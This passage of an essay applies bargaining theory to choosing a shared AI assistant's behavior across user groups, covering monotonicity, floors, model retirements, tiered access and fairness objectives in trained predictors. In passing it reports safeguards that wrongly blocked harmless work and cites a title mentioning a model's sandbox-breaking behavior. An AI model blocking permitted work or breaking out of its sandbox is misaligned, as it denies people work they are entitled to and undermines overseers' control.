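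This doesn't contradict Kalai's result that the egalitarian rule never hurts anyone. Minimizing the longest trip, like leximin, protects only the minimum that everyone is guaranteed, and that improved when the longest trip fell from 11 miles to 9. A strictly egalitarian planner would have had to remove the advantage of living near the midpoint from the start, for instance by making people close to the facility wait until their visit took as long as an 11-mile trip. Those people would then have gained from the new site.

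The same thing happens in Moulin's tennis example. Ann enjoys hitting a ball against a wall as much as playing with a partner, while Bob and Chris enjoy playing only with a partner. With one racquet, leximin gives it to Ann, since the others can't use it alone. With two, the three pairs take turns, and everyone plays two thirds of the time. The minimum rises from zero to two thirds, and Ann loses a third of her playing time.

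| Rule | Can someone lose when goods are added whose values add up? | When the goods are complements? | When there are more options for one shared decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | no | yes | yes |
| KS | only with three or more groups | yes | yes |
| Leximin | no | yes | yes |
| Egalitarian | no | no | no |

The assistant belongs in the last column. Its behavior, like the facility's site, is closer to what some groups want than to what others want. An upgrade makes new behaviors possible, and a rule that prioritizes the worst-off group may then select one that is further from what a previously well-served group wants.

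### What if each group gets its own version?

The developer could also give different groups different behaviors instead of choosing one for everyone. Moulin describes people who share one radio and each like only one of five stations. Under the egalitarian rule, each station plays a fifth of the time, and under the Nash solution, each plays in proportion to its number of fans. If everyone had their own radio, they could listen to their favorite station all the time and wouldn't need a rule for sharing.

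Suppose A and B can each have a separate version of the assistant, neither cares what the other's version does, and improving one version takes nothing away from the other. The feasible set is then a rectangle, and every Pareto optimal rule picks its far corner, where each group gets its ideal payoff. An expansion can't lower an ideal payoff, so no upgrade that keeps the versions separate in this way can hurt anyone. The egalitarian rule is the only one in the table that wastes possible gains, because it holds the better version down to the level of the other. With one shared assistant, that waste was needed to guarantee that no group loses from an upgrade, but here the other rules guarantee this without it.

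In practice, the versions would probably compete for the developer's computing power and staff. The groups would then be dividing resources again, so the choice of rule would depend on how those resources combine. The Nash solution would be safe if every hour of an engineer's work improved a version by an amount that didn't depend on anything else. It wouldn't be safe if improvements required engineers and computing power in fixed proportions and one group's version needed relatively more engineers than the other's.

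Separate versions also don't settle the disagreement if one group minds what the other's version does. B might object to blunt answers on controversial questions even if only A's users see them. The old assistant in the section on the Nash solution had two behaviors, worth (½, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose the developer can now give blunt answers to A and cautious ones to B. Both groups get the answers they want, but B's payoff falls by a third because it objects to A's version, so the arrangement is worth (1, ⅔).

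This is the same expansion as when the developer added direct answers with context, so B again loses a third of its payoff under the Nash solution, while both groups gain under KS. Adding the option of separate versions can therefore make a group worse off, even though the developer could still give everyone the same assistant.

Payments between the groups could prevent this. Suppose A and B can compensate each other with something, such as money, and each unit of it is worth one unit of utility to either group. The groups then do best to pick the arrangement with the highest total payoff and bargain over how to split that total. The total rises from 1.5 with the shared assistant to 1.67 with separate versions. The Nash solution splits it equally, so each group's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.83.

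Gugl and Leroux (2009), in *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, prove a more general result that also covers things everyone shares. They consider people for whom the best choice of what to produce doesn't depend on how the benefits are divided, though an extra dollar may be worth less to someone who already has many. If the disagreement point stays fixed, the Nash and utilitarian solutions make everyone gain together or lose together whenever production possibilities change. They also show that this independence between production and division is necessary for the result to hold for all the rules of this type that they consider.

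This condition is hard to meet when groups disagree about how an AI should answer controversial questions. A group that objects on principle may not accept money as compensation, or may want more money as it gets richer, and then the best behavior would depend on who had been paid. Payments would also have left B worse off with the old assistant, because B would have had to pay A a quarter of a unit and would have kept 0.75 instead of 1.

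## Can the last agreement serve as a floor?

So far, the groups have bargained from the same disagreement point. If they couldn't agree, the assistant declined the contested topics, however capable it had become. The developer could instead make each agreement the disagreement point for the next round. The groups would bargain again after every upgrade, and if they couldn't agree on anything new, the assistant would keep behaving as they last agreed.

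Using the last agreement as the disagreement point prevents losses under all the main rules. The Nash, KS, egalitarian and leximin solutions never give a group less than its disagreement payoff, so each agreement gives every group at least as much as the one before. The groups don't need a common scale, and they don't have to leave any gains unused. As the example with two rectangles showed, no rule that depends only on the current feasible set can be both fully Pareto optimal and strongly monotonic. Floors avoid this limit by making the outcome depend on earlier agreements too, but that dependence creates other problems.

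### Upgrades that change nothing

In the example where B lost a third of its payoff under the Nash solution, the old agreement was (½, 1) and the upgrade added a behavior with payoffs (1, ⅔). If the old agreement is the floor, B must get at least 1, which is also the most it can get, and A then can't get more than ½. The old agreement is therefore still Pareto optimal, and the groups have nothing left to bargain over. A gains nothing from the upgrade, which would have doubled its payoff without the floor.

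| Rule | Old assistant (A, B) | Upgraded, no floor | Upgraded, old agreement as floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.50, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.67) | (0.50, 1.00) |
| KS | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.83, 0.78) |
| Egalitarian | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.80) |

Under KS, the floor shifts the outcome slightly toward A. From (⅔, ⅔), A could gain up to 0.33 and B up to 0.22, and KS divides the new gains in that ratio.

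A floor can block very large gains. Suppose the last agreement is worth 2 to A, which is A's maximum, and 1 to B. An upgrade then adds a behavior worth 1.99 to A and 1,000 to B. Any lottery that gives B more than 1 gives A less than 2. Unless B can compensate A, A can therefore veto a gain of 999 for B to avoid losing 0.01.

If the last agreement is a floor, each additional group can veto changes that would make it worse off. In the earlier example, a model's two behaviors were worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) to A, B and C, and the Nash solution and Imai's version of KS both gave (½, ½, 1). When a later model adds (1, 1, 0), the payoffs still can't total more than 2. The old agreement already totals 2, so no group can gain unless another loses. The floor therefore keeps A and B at ½ each, although all three groups would get ⅔ if they bargained from zero.

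### The order of upgrades

In the earlier example with two rectangles, one assistant can give A up to 2 and B up to 1, a second can do the reverse, and a later model can do everything that either could. If the groups start with the first assistant, any Pareto optimal rule gives them (2, 1). That agreement is still Pareto optimal with the later model, so they keep it. If they start with the second assistant, they get (1, 2) and keep that. The final model and the rule are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on which ability the engineers finished first. Without floors, the Nash, KS and leximin solutions would all give (1.5, 1.5) with the later model.

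A developer that decides what to work on first can therefore decide which group comes out ahead, even if it applies the bargaining rule impartially.

The order matters less when an upgrade lets both groups gain. Suppose the later model can produce any payoffs that add up to at most 4. Bargaining from (0, 0), the groups would get (2, 2). Bargaining from (2, 1), the Nash and KS solutions both split the one remaining unit equally, which gives (2.5, 1.5). If the total were 100, the groups would get (50.5, 49.5). A would still be ahead by 1, but that lead is a smaller share of the larger total.

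### Step-by-step negotiation

Kalai proposed an axiom called step-by-step negotiation. Suppose a feasible set S lies inside a larger set T. The parties can bargain over T directly, or they can first agree on an outcome in S and then bargain over T with that outcome as the disagreement point. The axiom requires both procedures to lead to the same final agreement, provided the first agreement leaves room for everyone to gain.

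The egalitarian solution satisfies the axiom. Its first agreement lies on the 45-degree line from the disagreement point. A 45-degree line drawn from that agreement continues along the same line, so it leaves T at the same point. Whichever of the two assistants comes first, the groups agree on (1, 1), and with the later model they move to (1.5, 1.5). Other proportional solutions satisfy the axiom for the same reason, with a line of a different slope.

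In this example, the egalitarian solution reaches the same outcome in both orders only because it leaves gains unused. That was a drawback earlier, but here it leaves room for the next agreement. A Pareto optimal rule gives A its full 2 immediately, and the floor then prevents any later agreement from giving A less.

The axiom also implies that no group loses. If a rule never puts a group below its disagreement payoff, the second stage can't reduce what any group got in the first. By the axiom, bargaining over T directly gives the same result, so no group gets less in T than in S, even without a floor. Groups that want floors but don't want the result to depend on the order of bargaining therefore need a proportional solution, which requires a common scale. Under such a solution, adding a floor doesn't change the result.

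Weakening the axiom doesn't help much. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (Rachmilevitch, 2021) shows that a weaker version is enough to characterize the proportional solutions if small changes in the feasible set always have small effects on the outcome. Without that condition, two rules satisfy the weaker axiom and several standard ones. They are the egalitarian solution and the utilitarian rule limited to outcomes where nobody falls below the disagreement point. Even with that limit, the utilitarian rule can give one group all the gains, as it did with the server.

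### Guarantees before the next model exists

A floor can also protect the groups while they wait for a model whose abilities nobody knows yet. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) considers parties who know that the options in S will be available but not whether the additional ones in T will be. If they wait to find out and talks collapse in the meantime, they are left with their disagreement payoffs. A binding interim contract could insure them by raising those payoffs, but one of them may refuse to sign it if it would also affect the final agreement.

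Suppose the next model will either give the groups one unit to divide or be the upgrade from the first section, whose payoff set has corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). KS would give (½, ½) in the first case and (1.33, 0.67) in the second. If the groups guarantee each other ¼ in advance, the first outcome stays the same, but the second becomes (1.25, 0.75), which gives A less and therefore a reason not to sign. A guarantee that favors A could preserve the second outcome but would change the first, and no guarantee that raises both groups' disagreement payoffs preserves both outcomes. Under the egalitarian solution, the outcomes are (½, ½) and (1, 1), with or without the guarantee of ¼.

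Rachmilevitch's corresponding axiom, interim improvement, requires that some contract raise everyone's disagreement payoff without changing either possible agreement. Only the proportional solutions, again, satisfy it together with translation invariance, continuity and the condition that nobody falls below the disagreement point. Leximin satisfies interim improvement but fails step-by-step negotiation (and continuity). A small equal guarantee doesn't change the leximin agreement, but a complete first agreement such as (2, 1) does.

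The groups could also decide now what they will do with each possible model. Rachmilevitch replies that such contracts may be complicated and costly, and that they don't protect anyone until the uncertainty is over. For a shared assistant, the groups would also have to describe the abilities of models that nobody has built.

### Many small upgrades

Capability may grow in many small steps instead of a few large ones. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) studies a feasible set that grows continuously, where each agreement is the disagreement point for the next. The paper proves that as the steps shrink, the Nash and KS solutions converge to the same path.

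To see why, let f(x) be the time at which the payoffs x first become feasible, and let fᵢ be the rate at which this time increases with group i's payoff. During a short period Δt, group i could gain about Δt/fᵢ if it got all the benefit of the progress. The options above the last agreement form a small triangle (or its counterpart for more than two groups), and here both rules give each of the n groups 1/n of the most it could gain. Group i's payoff therefore grows at the rate 1/(n × fᵢ).

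Along this path every group keeps gaining and every agreement is Pareto optimal. The path depends only on how each group ranks the outcomes, so the groups don't need a common scale or a measure of how strongly each prefers one outcome to another. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that for a single two-party problem, no rule based only on rankings is both symmetric and Pareto optimal. The rule here also uses the history of the feasible set, which a single problem doesn't contain.

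But groups that benefit earlier still end up with more. Suppose progress s runs from 0 to 1, and at every stage the feasible set is a triangle. At the end, the groups can have any payoffs that add up to at most 2. If their ideal payoffs are equal at every stage, they finish at (1, 1). Now suppose A's ideal payoff is 2√s and B's is 2s, so at s = ¼ A's is 1 and B's is ½. The agreements then follow the path (4√s/3, 2s/3) and finish at (1.33, 0.67). A gets twice as much as B, even though the final feasible set is the same for both.

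The model of O'Neill and colleagues also assumes that everyone can always gain something more. It doesn't cover upgrades that leave the last agreement Pareto optimal, as in the example where A gained nothing.

The parties may also disagree about the number of steps. *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints* (Hu and Rocheteau, 2020) models a buyer with limited funds who negotiates with a seller over a divisible good. If they negotiate everything in one round, they reach the Nash solution. If they divide the good into ever smaller portions and negotiate each in turn, the result approaches one of Kalai's proportional solutions. The buyer prefers one round, while the seller prefers as many as possible, because the division shifts in the buyer's favor once the buyer's funds run short, and selling gradually delays that.

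Hu and Rocheteau also mention a game of Fershtman's in which two players divide two pies one after the other. Each player wants to start with the pie it values least and the other player values most. In the example with two assistants, by contrast, A wants the assistant that favors A to come first. Which order helps a group seems to depend on how the negotiation works, but in both cases the parties have a reason to fight over the order.

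### Refusing a good agreement

If every agreement becomes a floor, a group may refuse one that would benefit it now. Suppose B knows that the assistant that favors A will be followed by the model that can do everything. If B accepts (2, 1), it gets 1 now and 1 in every later period. If it refuses, both groups get nothing until the later model arrives, but then they bargain from (0, 0) and B gets 1.5 per period. B gets more in total by refusing if the later model stays in use more than twice as long as the first. In the meantime, the groups forgo an assistant that could have given both their ideal payoffs. Under the egalitarian solution, B has no such reason to refuse, because it will get 1.5 from the later model whether or not it accepts.

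*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) analyzes the same incentive in legislatures, where a law usually stays in force until lawmakers change it. In the basic model, two players with changing preferences repeatedly choose between two policies, and the current policy stays in place unless both vote to change it. Each player gives up some immediate benefit so that the policy it wants will be the default when they later disagree. For instance, fiscal conservatives may oppose a spending increase they would otherwise support in a recession, because liberals could later veto a return to lower spending.

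The players therefore disagree more often than their actual preferences conflict, and if they are patient enough, they may stop changing policy altogether. Dziuda and Loeper add in the 2016 published version that this gridlock can occur between players with arbitrarily similar preferences. The problem gets worse when a change needs more people's consent, because agreement is harder to reach, which makes the default last longer and more worth defending. So the problem is worse for floors with many groups, since every group has to consent.

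Dziuda and Loeper find that a default set independently of the last agreement can do better, and they support sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a fixed date. A floor that expired would give B less reason to refuse (2, 1), but it would also protect A less, since A could lose part of its payoff on the expiry date.

### Who benefits, and who can enforce the floor?

Floors favor the groups that did well in the first agreement, as B did in the Nash example. If the old assistant served B better only because of a technical limitation, B keeps the advantage after the limitation is gone. A group that starts using the assistant later has no earlier agreement to set its floor, and can get only what the other groups' floors leave.

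A floor also has to be enforceable. The last agreement can serve as the disagreement point only if B can keep the old behavior without A's consent or the developer's goodwill. In Hu and Rocheteau's game, earlier deals survive if a later round fails. They contrast this with Stole and Zwiebel's model of wage bargaining, in which a failed round erases all previous agreements. A shared assistant would be closer to the second case if the developer could retire the old model while the groups were negotiating over the new one.

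Keeping the old model available is the most direct way to make the floor credible. The developer could also commit to making the new model reproduce the old behavior on request, but B would then need a way to check that it did.

If the old model stays available, the developer could let B's users keep it while A's users switch to the new one. B's floor would then no longer hold A back, which removes the main drawback of a floor. But as with separate versions, B could still lose if it objects to what the new model does for A's users.

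## Is real AI progress an expansion of what each group can have?

Every guarantee so far assumes that an upgrade is an expansion, meaning that all the old combinations of payoffs stay feasible and the disagreement point doesn't move. Real AI progress often fails to meet these conditions. Developers withdraw old models and offer some abilities only to selected customers, and a new model can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. AI can also move the disagreement point by changing people's lives whether or not they agree to anything. A group can therefore lose after an upgrade even if the developer uses a strongly monotonic rule.

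### Finding the cause of a loss

To find out why a group lost, we can make the changes one at a time and see what the rule selects after each. We add the new behaviors to the old ones, then remove whatever the developer has withdrawn, then change the disagreement payoffs. The monotonicity conditions cover only losses that appear when we add behaviors. (Adding has to come first. If we removed an old model before adding its replacement, the removal would seem to cost everyone everything.)

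In the example where B lost a third of its payoff under the Nash solution, the old assistant's behaviors were worth (½, 1) and (1, 0). The upgrade added direct answers with context, worth (1, ⅔). Suppose the developer also retires the old model, leaving only the new behavior.

| Rule | Old model (A, B) | Old and new together | New model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.50, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.67) | (1.00, 0.67) |
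| KS | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.80, 0.80) | (1.00, 0.67) |
| Egalitarian | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.67, 0.67) |

Under the Nash solution, the bargaining rule causes all of B's loss. Keeping the old model as one more option wouldn't help B, but using the last agreement as a floor would. Under KS, B ends up where it started only because it loses the 0.13 it gained from the upgrade when the old model is retired. Under the egalitarian rule, both groups lose their gain from the upgrade when this happens.

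### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again, with about two weeks' notice.

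In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI had since let users of newer models choose a tone and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That number may understate the demand, because OpenAI may have included people without a subscription in the total, and they could not choose GPT-4o.

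Wu (2026) studied the objectors in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, using a language model to classify 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model, 31 percent mentioned its style or the quality of its responses, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count toward two reasons. The sample averages almost ten posts per account and describes people who joined a protest, not ChatGPT's users in general.

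The complaint about replacements matters most for the theory because an expansion requires the old payoffs to stay available, even if the old model is retired. If GPT-5.2 with the right settings had been as good for these users as GPT-4o, they would have lost nothing when GPT-4o was retired. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that the successors were "cold" and "robotic" by assessing several generations of GPT models, and found that empathy was not what had changed. But about a ninth of the posts that gave reasons cited personalized support or a history of working together, which a warmer tone may not replace.

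It is also unclear how much of the loss should count. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. If some users' attachment to GPT-4o was bad for them, they lost less than their protests suggest. Bargaining theory takes each group's utility as given, so it can't settle this.

Whether the feasible set shrank depends on how we define it. OpenAI could still run GPT-4o and kept offering an older version to software developers, though on February 17 it withdrew the version closest to ChatGPT's. If the set contains only what OpenAI offers ChatGPT's users, the set shrank, and no monotonicity guarantee applies. If it contains everything OpenAI could offer them, the old options remained, and the users lost because of how OpenAI chose among them, which a strongly monotonic rule would have prevented.

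The broader definition seems better for a guarantee, because otherwise a developer could get around any promise by withdrawing a behavior before the groups start bargaining. But it still has to allow for the cost of keeping old behaviors available. OpenAI says retiring old models lets it focus on the ones most people use, but it doesn't estimate what keeping GPT-4o would have cost.

The Nash and egalitarian solutions satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so when the set shrinks, the compromise stays the same if it didn't use any of the withdrawn behaviors. The KS solution doesn't satisfy this condition. In the earlier example from Luce and Raiffa, an upgrade moved the KS solution from (⅓, ⅔) to (½, ½). Undoing the upgrade would cut A's payoff back to ⅓, even though (½, ½) would still be available.

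Strong monotonicity also implies that no group can gain when options disappear, but a group can gain this way under the Nash solution. In the example above, withdrawing direct answers with context while keeping the old behaviors would raise B's payoff from 0.67 to 1, which gives B a reason to campaign against those answers. Neither property would have helped GPT-4o's users if the option they were using was truly gone.

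### A new model that is worse at something

Many ChatGPT users also thought that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) classified posts on that Reddit forum. Around GPT-5's release, 12 percent of posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, and 11 percent objected to the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control. Overall, 1,332 posts contained at least one of these complaints or a complaint about lost conversations. The study found emotional engagement with the model in about 30 percent of them, so attachment probably doesn't explain most of the anger.

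Some complaints were about particular tasks. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a user who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction and reported that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't. Such reports describe what users perceived and don't measure whether performance declined.

Even a measured decline wouldn't prove that the feasible set had shrunk. Suppose a new model does better than the old one on most tests, but on a quiz of 1,000 factual questions it gives 60 wrong answers instead of 20, because it guesses more often when it doesn't know. A user who needs the model to admit what it doesn't know may be worse off, while someone who mainly wants general ability is better off. But the quiz measures how the model behaves under particular settings, and an instruction to decline when unsure might bring the wrong answers back to 20. If it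 did, the old payoff would still be feasible.

A developer can also keep the old model and use it for the tasks it does better. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had picked. Users of GPT-4o disliked this, but the same technique could send critiques of fiction to the model that is better at them. As long as the old model stays available, the two models together offer everything the old one did, and all the guarantees apply. A regression removes options only if the developer has withdrawn the old model and no setting of the new one restores the old result.

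An uneven improvement can still be an expansion. If an upgrade makes an assistant much better in English and slightly better in Swahili, speakers of both languages have more options than before. The Swahili speakers can still lose under KS, but the bargaining rule would cause that loss, and a rule that satisfies strong monotonicity would prevent it.

Treating a large group as one party can also hide losses for some of its members. Suppose 90 percent of a group gains 0.1 from a new model, while the other 10 percent, who speak a dialect it handles badly, lose 0.5. The group's average rises by 0.04. If the developer uses this average as the group's utility, the change looks like an expansion and the guarantee holds, but it doesn't protect the dialect speakers, who would need to count as a separate party.

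### One model with two levels of access

A developer may also offer a capability only to some people. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations must apply to use Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

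The safeguards also affect harmless work. When the first version came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to an example in Anthropic's own results for version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity.

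Anthropic has since loosened some restrictions. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

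A release like this can still expand what ordinary users can have. On blocked topics they get answers from a model they already had, and on other topics they get a better one. The monotonicity guarantees then apply, so nobody loses, but some users may get no share of the new ability.

Suppose the old model is worth 1 to ordinary users and 1 to verified organizations. The new model could be worth 2 to either, but the safeguards hold ordinary users at 1. The Nash, KS and leximin solutions all give the organizations 2 and ordinary users 1. The egalitarian rule gives both groups 1, so the organizations can't benefit from Mythos until ordinary users gain too. That would be hard to defend if security teams can use Mythos to repair software that everyone depends on. (If they can, ordinary users also gain from Mythos, and the egalitarian rule would allow the organizations to gain equally.)

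The ordinary users' ideal payoff depends on whether the safeguards prevent serious damage or merely block harmless research. A toxicologist without access might object that the model could be worth 2 to ordinary users, so KS should use 2 as their ideal payoff. KS, which gives each group the same fraction of its ideal payoff, would then give each group 1, as the egalitarian rule does. But if open access would let attackers do enough damage to push others below their disagreement payoffs, the ordinary users' ideal payoff is still 1.

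### When a group's fallback changes

Even people who never use an AI system can lose from its progress. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October 2026, as AI systems were solving well-known open problems. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76 percent expected it to be harder to get an academic position.

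One respondent worried that a university could choose between buying AI tokens and funding a postdoc who costs twenty times as much. Another feared that the job market would favor those who can afford the most powerful models. Of the respondents who used a subscription and said how they paid for it, 62 percent used their own money.

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey isn't rigorous data collection. It spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measured expectations rather than actual job losses, and some respondents thought demand for mathematicians might rise. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions.

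If the respondents are right, a young mathematician can't avoid the loss by refusing to use AI or by rejecting a proposal about how it should behave, because universities and funders will respond to what AI can do either way. In the bargaining model, this means the mathematicians' disagreement payoff has fallen.

William Thomson studied such changes in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987). He held the feasible set fixed and required that a party not lose when its own disagreement payoff rises and the others' stay the same. The Nash, KS and egalitarian solutions all satisfy this condition, which also implies that a party can't gain when its disagreement payoff falls. So people whom AI progress has already made worse off without an agreement may also get less from one.

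The size of the reduction depends on the rule. Suppose, for the old assistant from the start of this section, that A's disagreement payoff falls from 0 to −½ while B's stays at 0.

| Rule | A's disagreement payoff is 0 (A, B) | A's disagreement payoff is −½ (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.50, 1.00) | (0.50, 1.00) |
| KS | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.63, 0.75) |
| Egalitarian | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.50, 1.00) |

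A loses the most here under the egalitarian rule, even though an expansion never makes A worse off under that rule. A's gains are measured from −½, so even a poor agreement counts as a large gain for A. KS gives each group three quarters of its largest possible gain, so A loses less than under the egalitarian rule. The Nash solution doesn't change because B already has its maximum.

For two parties, Rachmilevitch (2010) proves in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* that KS always gives a party more when its disagreement payoff rises, unless both can have their ideal payoffs at once, whereas the Nash solution sometimes gives it nothing extra. KS is the only rule that has this monotonicity property and also satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and a form of independence that applies only when deleting options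 leaves the ideal point unchanged. Rachmilevitch calls the property a fairness axiom, but a group that expects AI to weaken its position may disagree, because the property also guarantees that the group will lose when its disagreement payoff falls.

Thomson also considered a stronger condition, that nobody else gains when one party's disagreement payoff rises. Bossert (1994) explains in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* that with three or more parties, the egalitarian rule satisfies this condition but Nash and KS don't. Under Nash or KS, one group can therefore lose because another group's disagreement payoff has fallen.

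Suppose an assistant has one behavior that fully satisfies A and C and another that fully satisfies B. The payoffs to A, B and C, in that order, are (1, 0, 1) for the first behavior and (0, 1, 0) for the second, and A's disagreement payoff falls from ½ to 0.

| Rule | A's disagreement payoff is ½ (A, B, C) | A's disagreement payoff is 0 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.79, 0.21, 0.79) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) |
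| KS | (0.75, 0.25, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |
| Egalitarian | (0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

Under the Nash solution, C loses 0.12 although neither its options nor its disagreement payoff has changed. It wants the same behavior as A and was benefiting from A's strong position. KS leaves C's payoff unchanged here. Under the egalitarian rule, B and C both gain 0.25. Bossert proves that this rule always affects the other groups equally, and that it is the only rule with this property that also satisfies continuity and two standard conditions.

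An upgrade can expand the options and lower someone's disagreement payoff at the same time. Suppose the payoffs of mathematicians and other users can total at most 1, and their disagreement payoffs are 0.4 and 0. All three rules divide the remaining 0.6 equally, which gives the mathematicians 0.7 and the others 0.3. An upgrade raises the total to 1.2 but reduces the mathematicians' disagreement payoff to 0, so both groups now get 0.6. The expansion alone would have raised the mathematicians' payoff by 0.1, but the change in their disagreement payoff lowered it by 0.2. They lose even though each rule's guarantee still holds.

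A developer could restore the guarantee by continuing to use the old disagreement payoffs in its calculation. The mathematicians would get 0.8 and the other users 0.4. The other users would still have reason to accept, because they would get nothing without an agreement. This calculation wouldn't predict what the groups would negotiate on their own, since the mathematicians can no longer get 0.4 by refusing. But an arbitrator could choose this split to compensate the mathematicians.

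To do this, someone would have to estimate what the mathematicians would have had without the AI, and the estimate would become less reliable every year. The assistant must also be able to provide the compensation. If nothing it does can make up for a lost academic career, the old disagreement payoff is no longer feasible, so no bargaining rule can restore it.

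## Have these rules been applied to trained models?

The payoffs so far have been invented, but when a model predicts something measurable, such as income, we can calculate each group's payoff from data. Han and colleagues show that several established training methods are then equivalent to bargaining rules. As in the first section, the groups share one predictor and fall back on a crude baseline if they disagree. A richer class of models, such as one that can use more facts about each person, gives the groups a larger feasible set.

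### Training objectives as bargaining rules

Han and colleagues measure how well a predictor serves a group by its relative improvement. Suppose the baseline has an average error of 10 on a group, the best predictor for that group has an error of 6, and the shared predictor has an error of 7. The shared predictor achieves 3 of the 4 points of possible improvement, or 75 percent. The KS rule is based on this fraction, so a developer who maximizes the smallest relative improvement is applying the KS rule. For more than two groups, they use Imai's leximin version.

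Other objectives that developers use to protect the worst-served group correspond to different rules.

| Training objective | What it does | Bargaining rule |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) | minimizes the largest error of any group | Rawlsian |
| Maximin explained variance | maximizes the smallest reduction in error from the baseline | egalitarian |
| Minimax regret | minimizes the largest gap between a group's error and its lowest possible error | equal loss |
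| Maximin relative improvement | maximizes the smallest fraction of the possible reduction | KS |

The Rawlsian rule raises the lowest utility and does not use the disagreement point. Group DRO therefore concentrates on the group with the largest error, even if most of that error is noise that no predictor could remove. The equal loss rule instead makes every group, where possible, fall short of its ideal payoff by the same amount.

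All the objectives except relative improvement compare amounts of error between groups, so they need a common scale. A common scale is easier to find here than for an assistant's users, because errors in predicting income are already in the same units for everyone. Han and colleagues object that equal amounts of error can still mean different things when one group's income is much easier to predict than the other's.

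### What the census data show

To find out how common such differences are, they used the 2018 American Community Survey to predict the income of full-time employees. They divided workers by sex or by race (white and non-white) in each of the 50 states, and used one of four features at a time: age, education, marital status, or whether the person was the household's reference person. For each of the resulting 400 configurations, they calculated how much the best linear model could reduce each group's error.

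The larger of the two groups' possible reductions was at most 1.25 times the smaller in 27 percent of the configurations and more than twice the smaller in 26 percent. Education was about equally useful for predicting men's and women's incomes in most states. For householder status, the possible reductions for white and non-white workers differed by more than a factor of two in 86 percent of states.

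In North Dakota, their most striking example, age can reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

| Objective | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% (−0.74 units) | 82% (8.2 units) |
| Relative improvement | 57% (0.57 units) | 57% (5.7 units) |

Minimax regret leaves both groups about 1.8 units short of their best result. Non-white workers still get better predictions than they would from a model that ignored age, but white workers get worse ones. Relative improvement can't leave a group below that baseline as long as the baseline is one of the available predictors.

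It is less clear that (57%, 57%) is the fairer outcome. Moving there from minimax regret raises error for non-white workers by 2.5 units and lowers it for white workers by only 1.3, which does more harm than good if a unit of error matters equally to everyone. The stronger argument for (57%, 57%) is that white workers would have no reason to accept a shared predictor that works worse for them than the baseline.

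Han and colleagues also define the ideal payoff more broadly than we do. They consider every predictor in the class, including those that leave another group below the baseline, the variant Kıbrıs attributes to Kalai and Rosenthal. In the North Dakota result, a predictor that gives non-white workers 82 percent already puts white workers below the baseline, so the one that gives non-white workers 100 percent must too. Excluding such predictors would lower the non-white workers' ideal payoff, so KS would give white workers more than 57 percent of their possible improvement and non-white workers less.

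Relative improvement can be hard to estimate in practice because it divides by the possible reduction in error. When that reduction is small, a small mistake in estimating it changes the fraction a lot. Han and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows as the smallest possible reduction shrinks.

### Does a richer model benefit every group?

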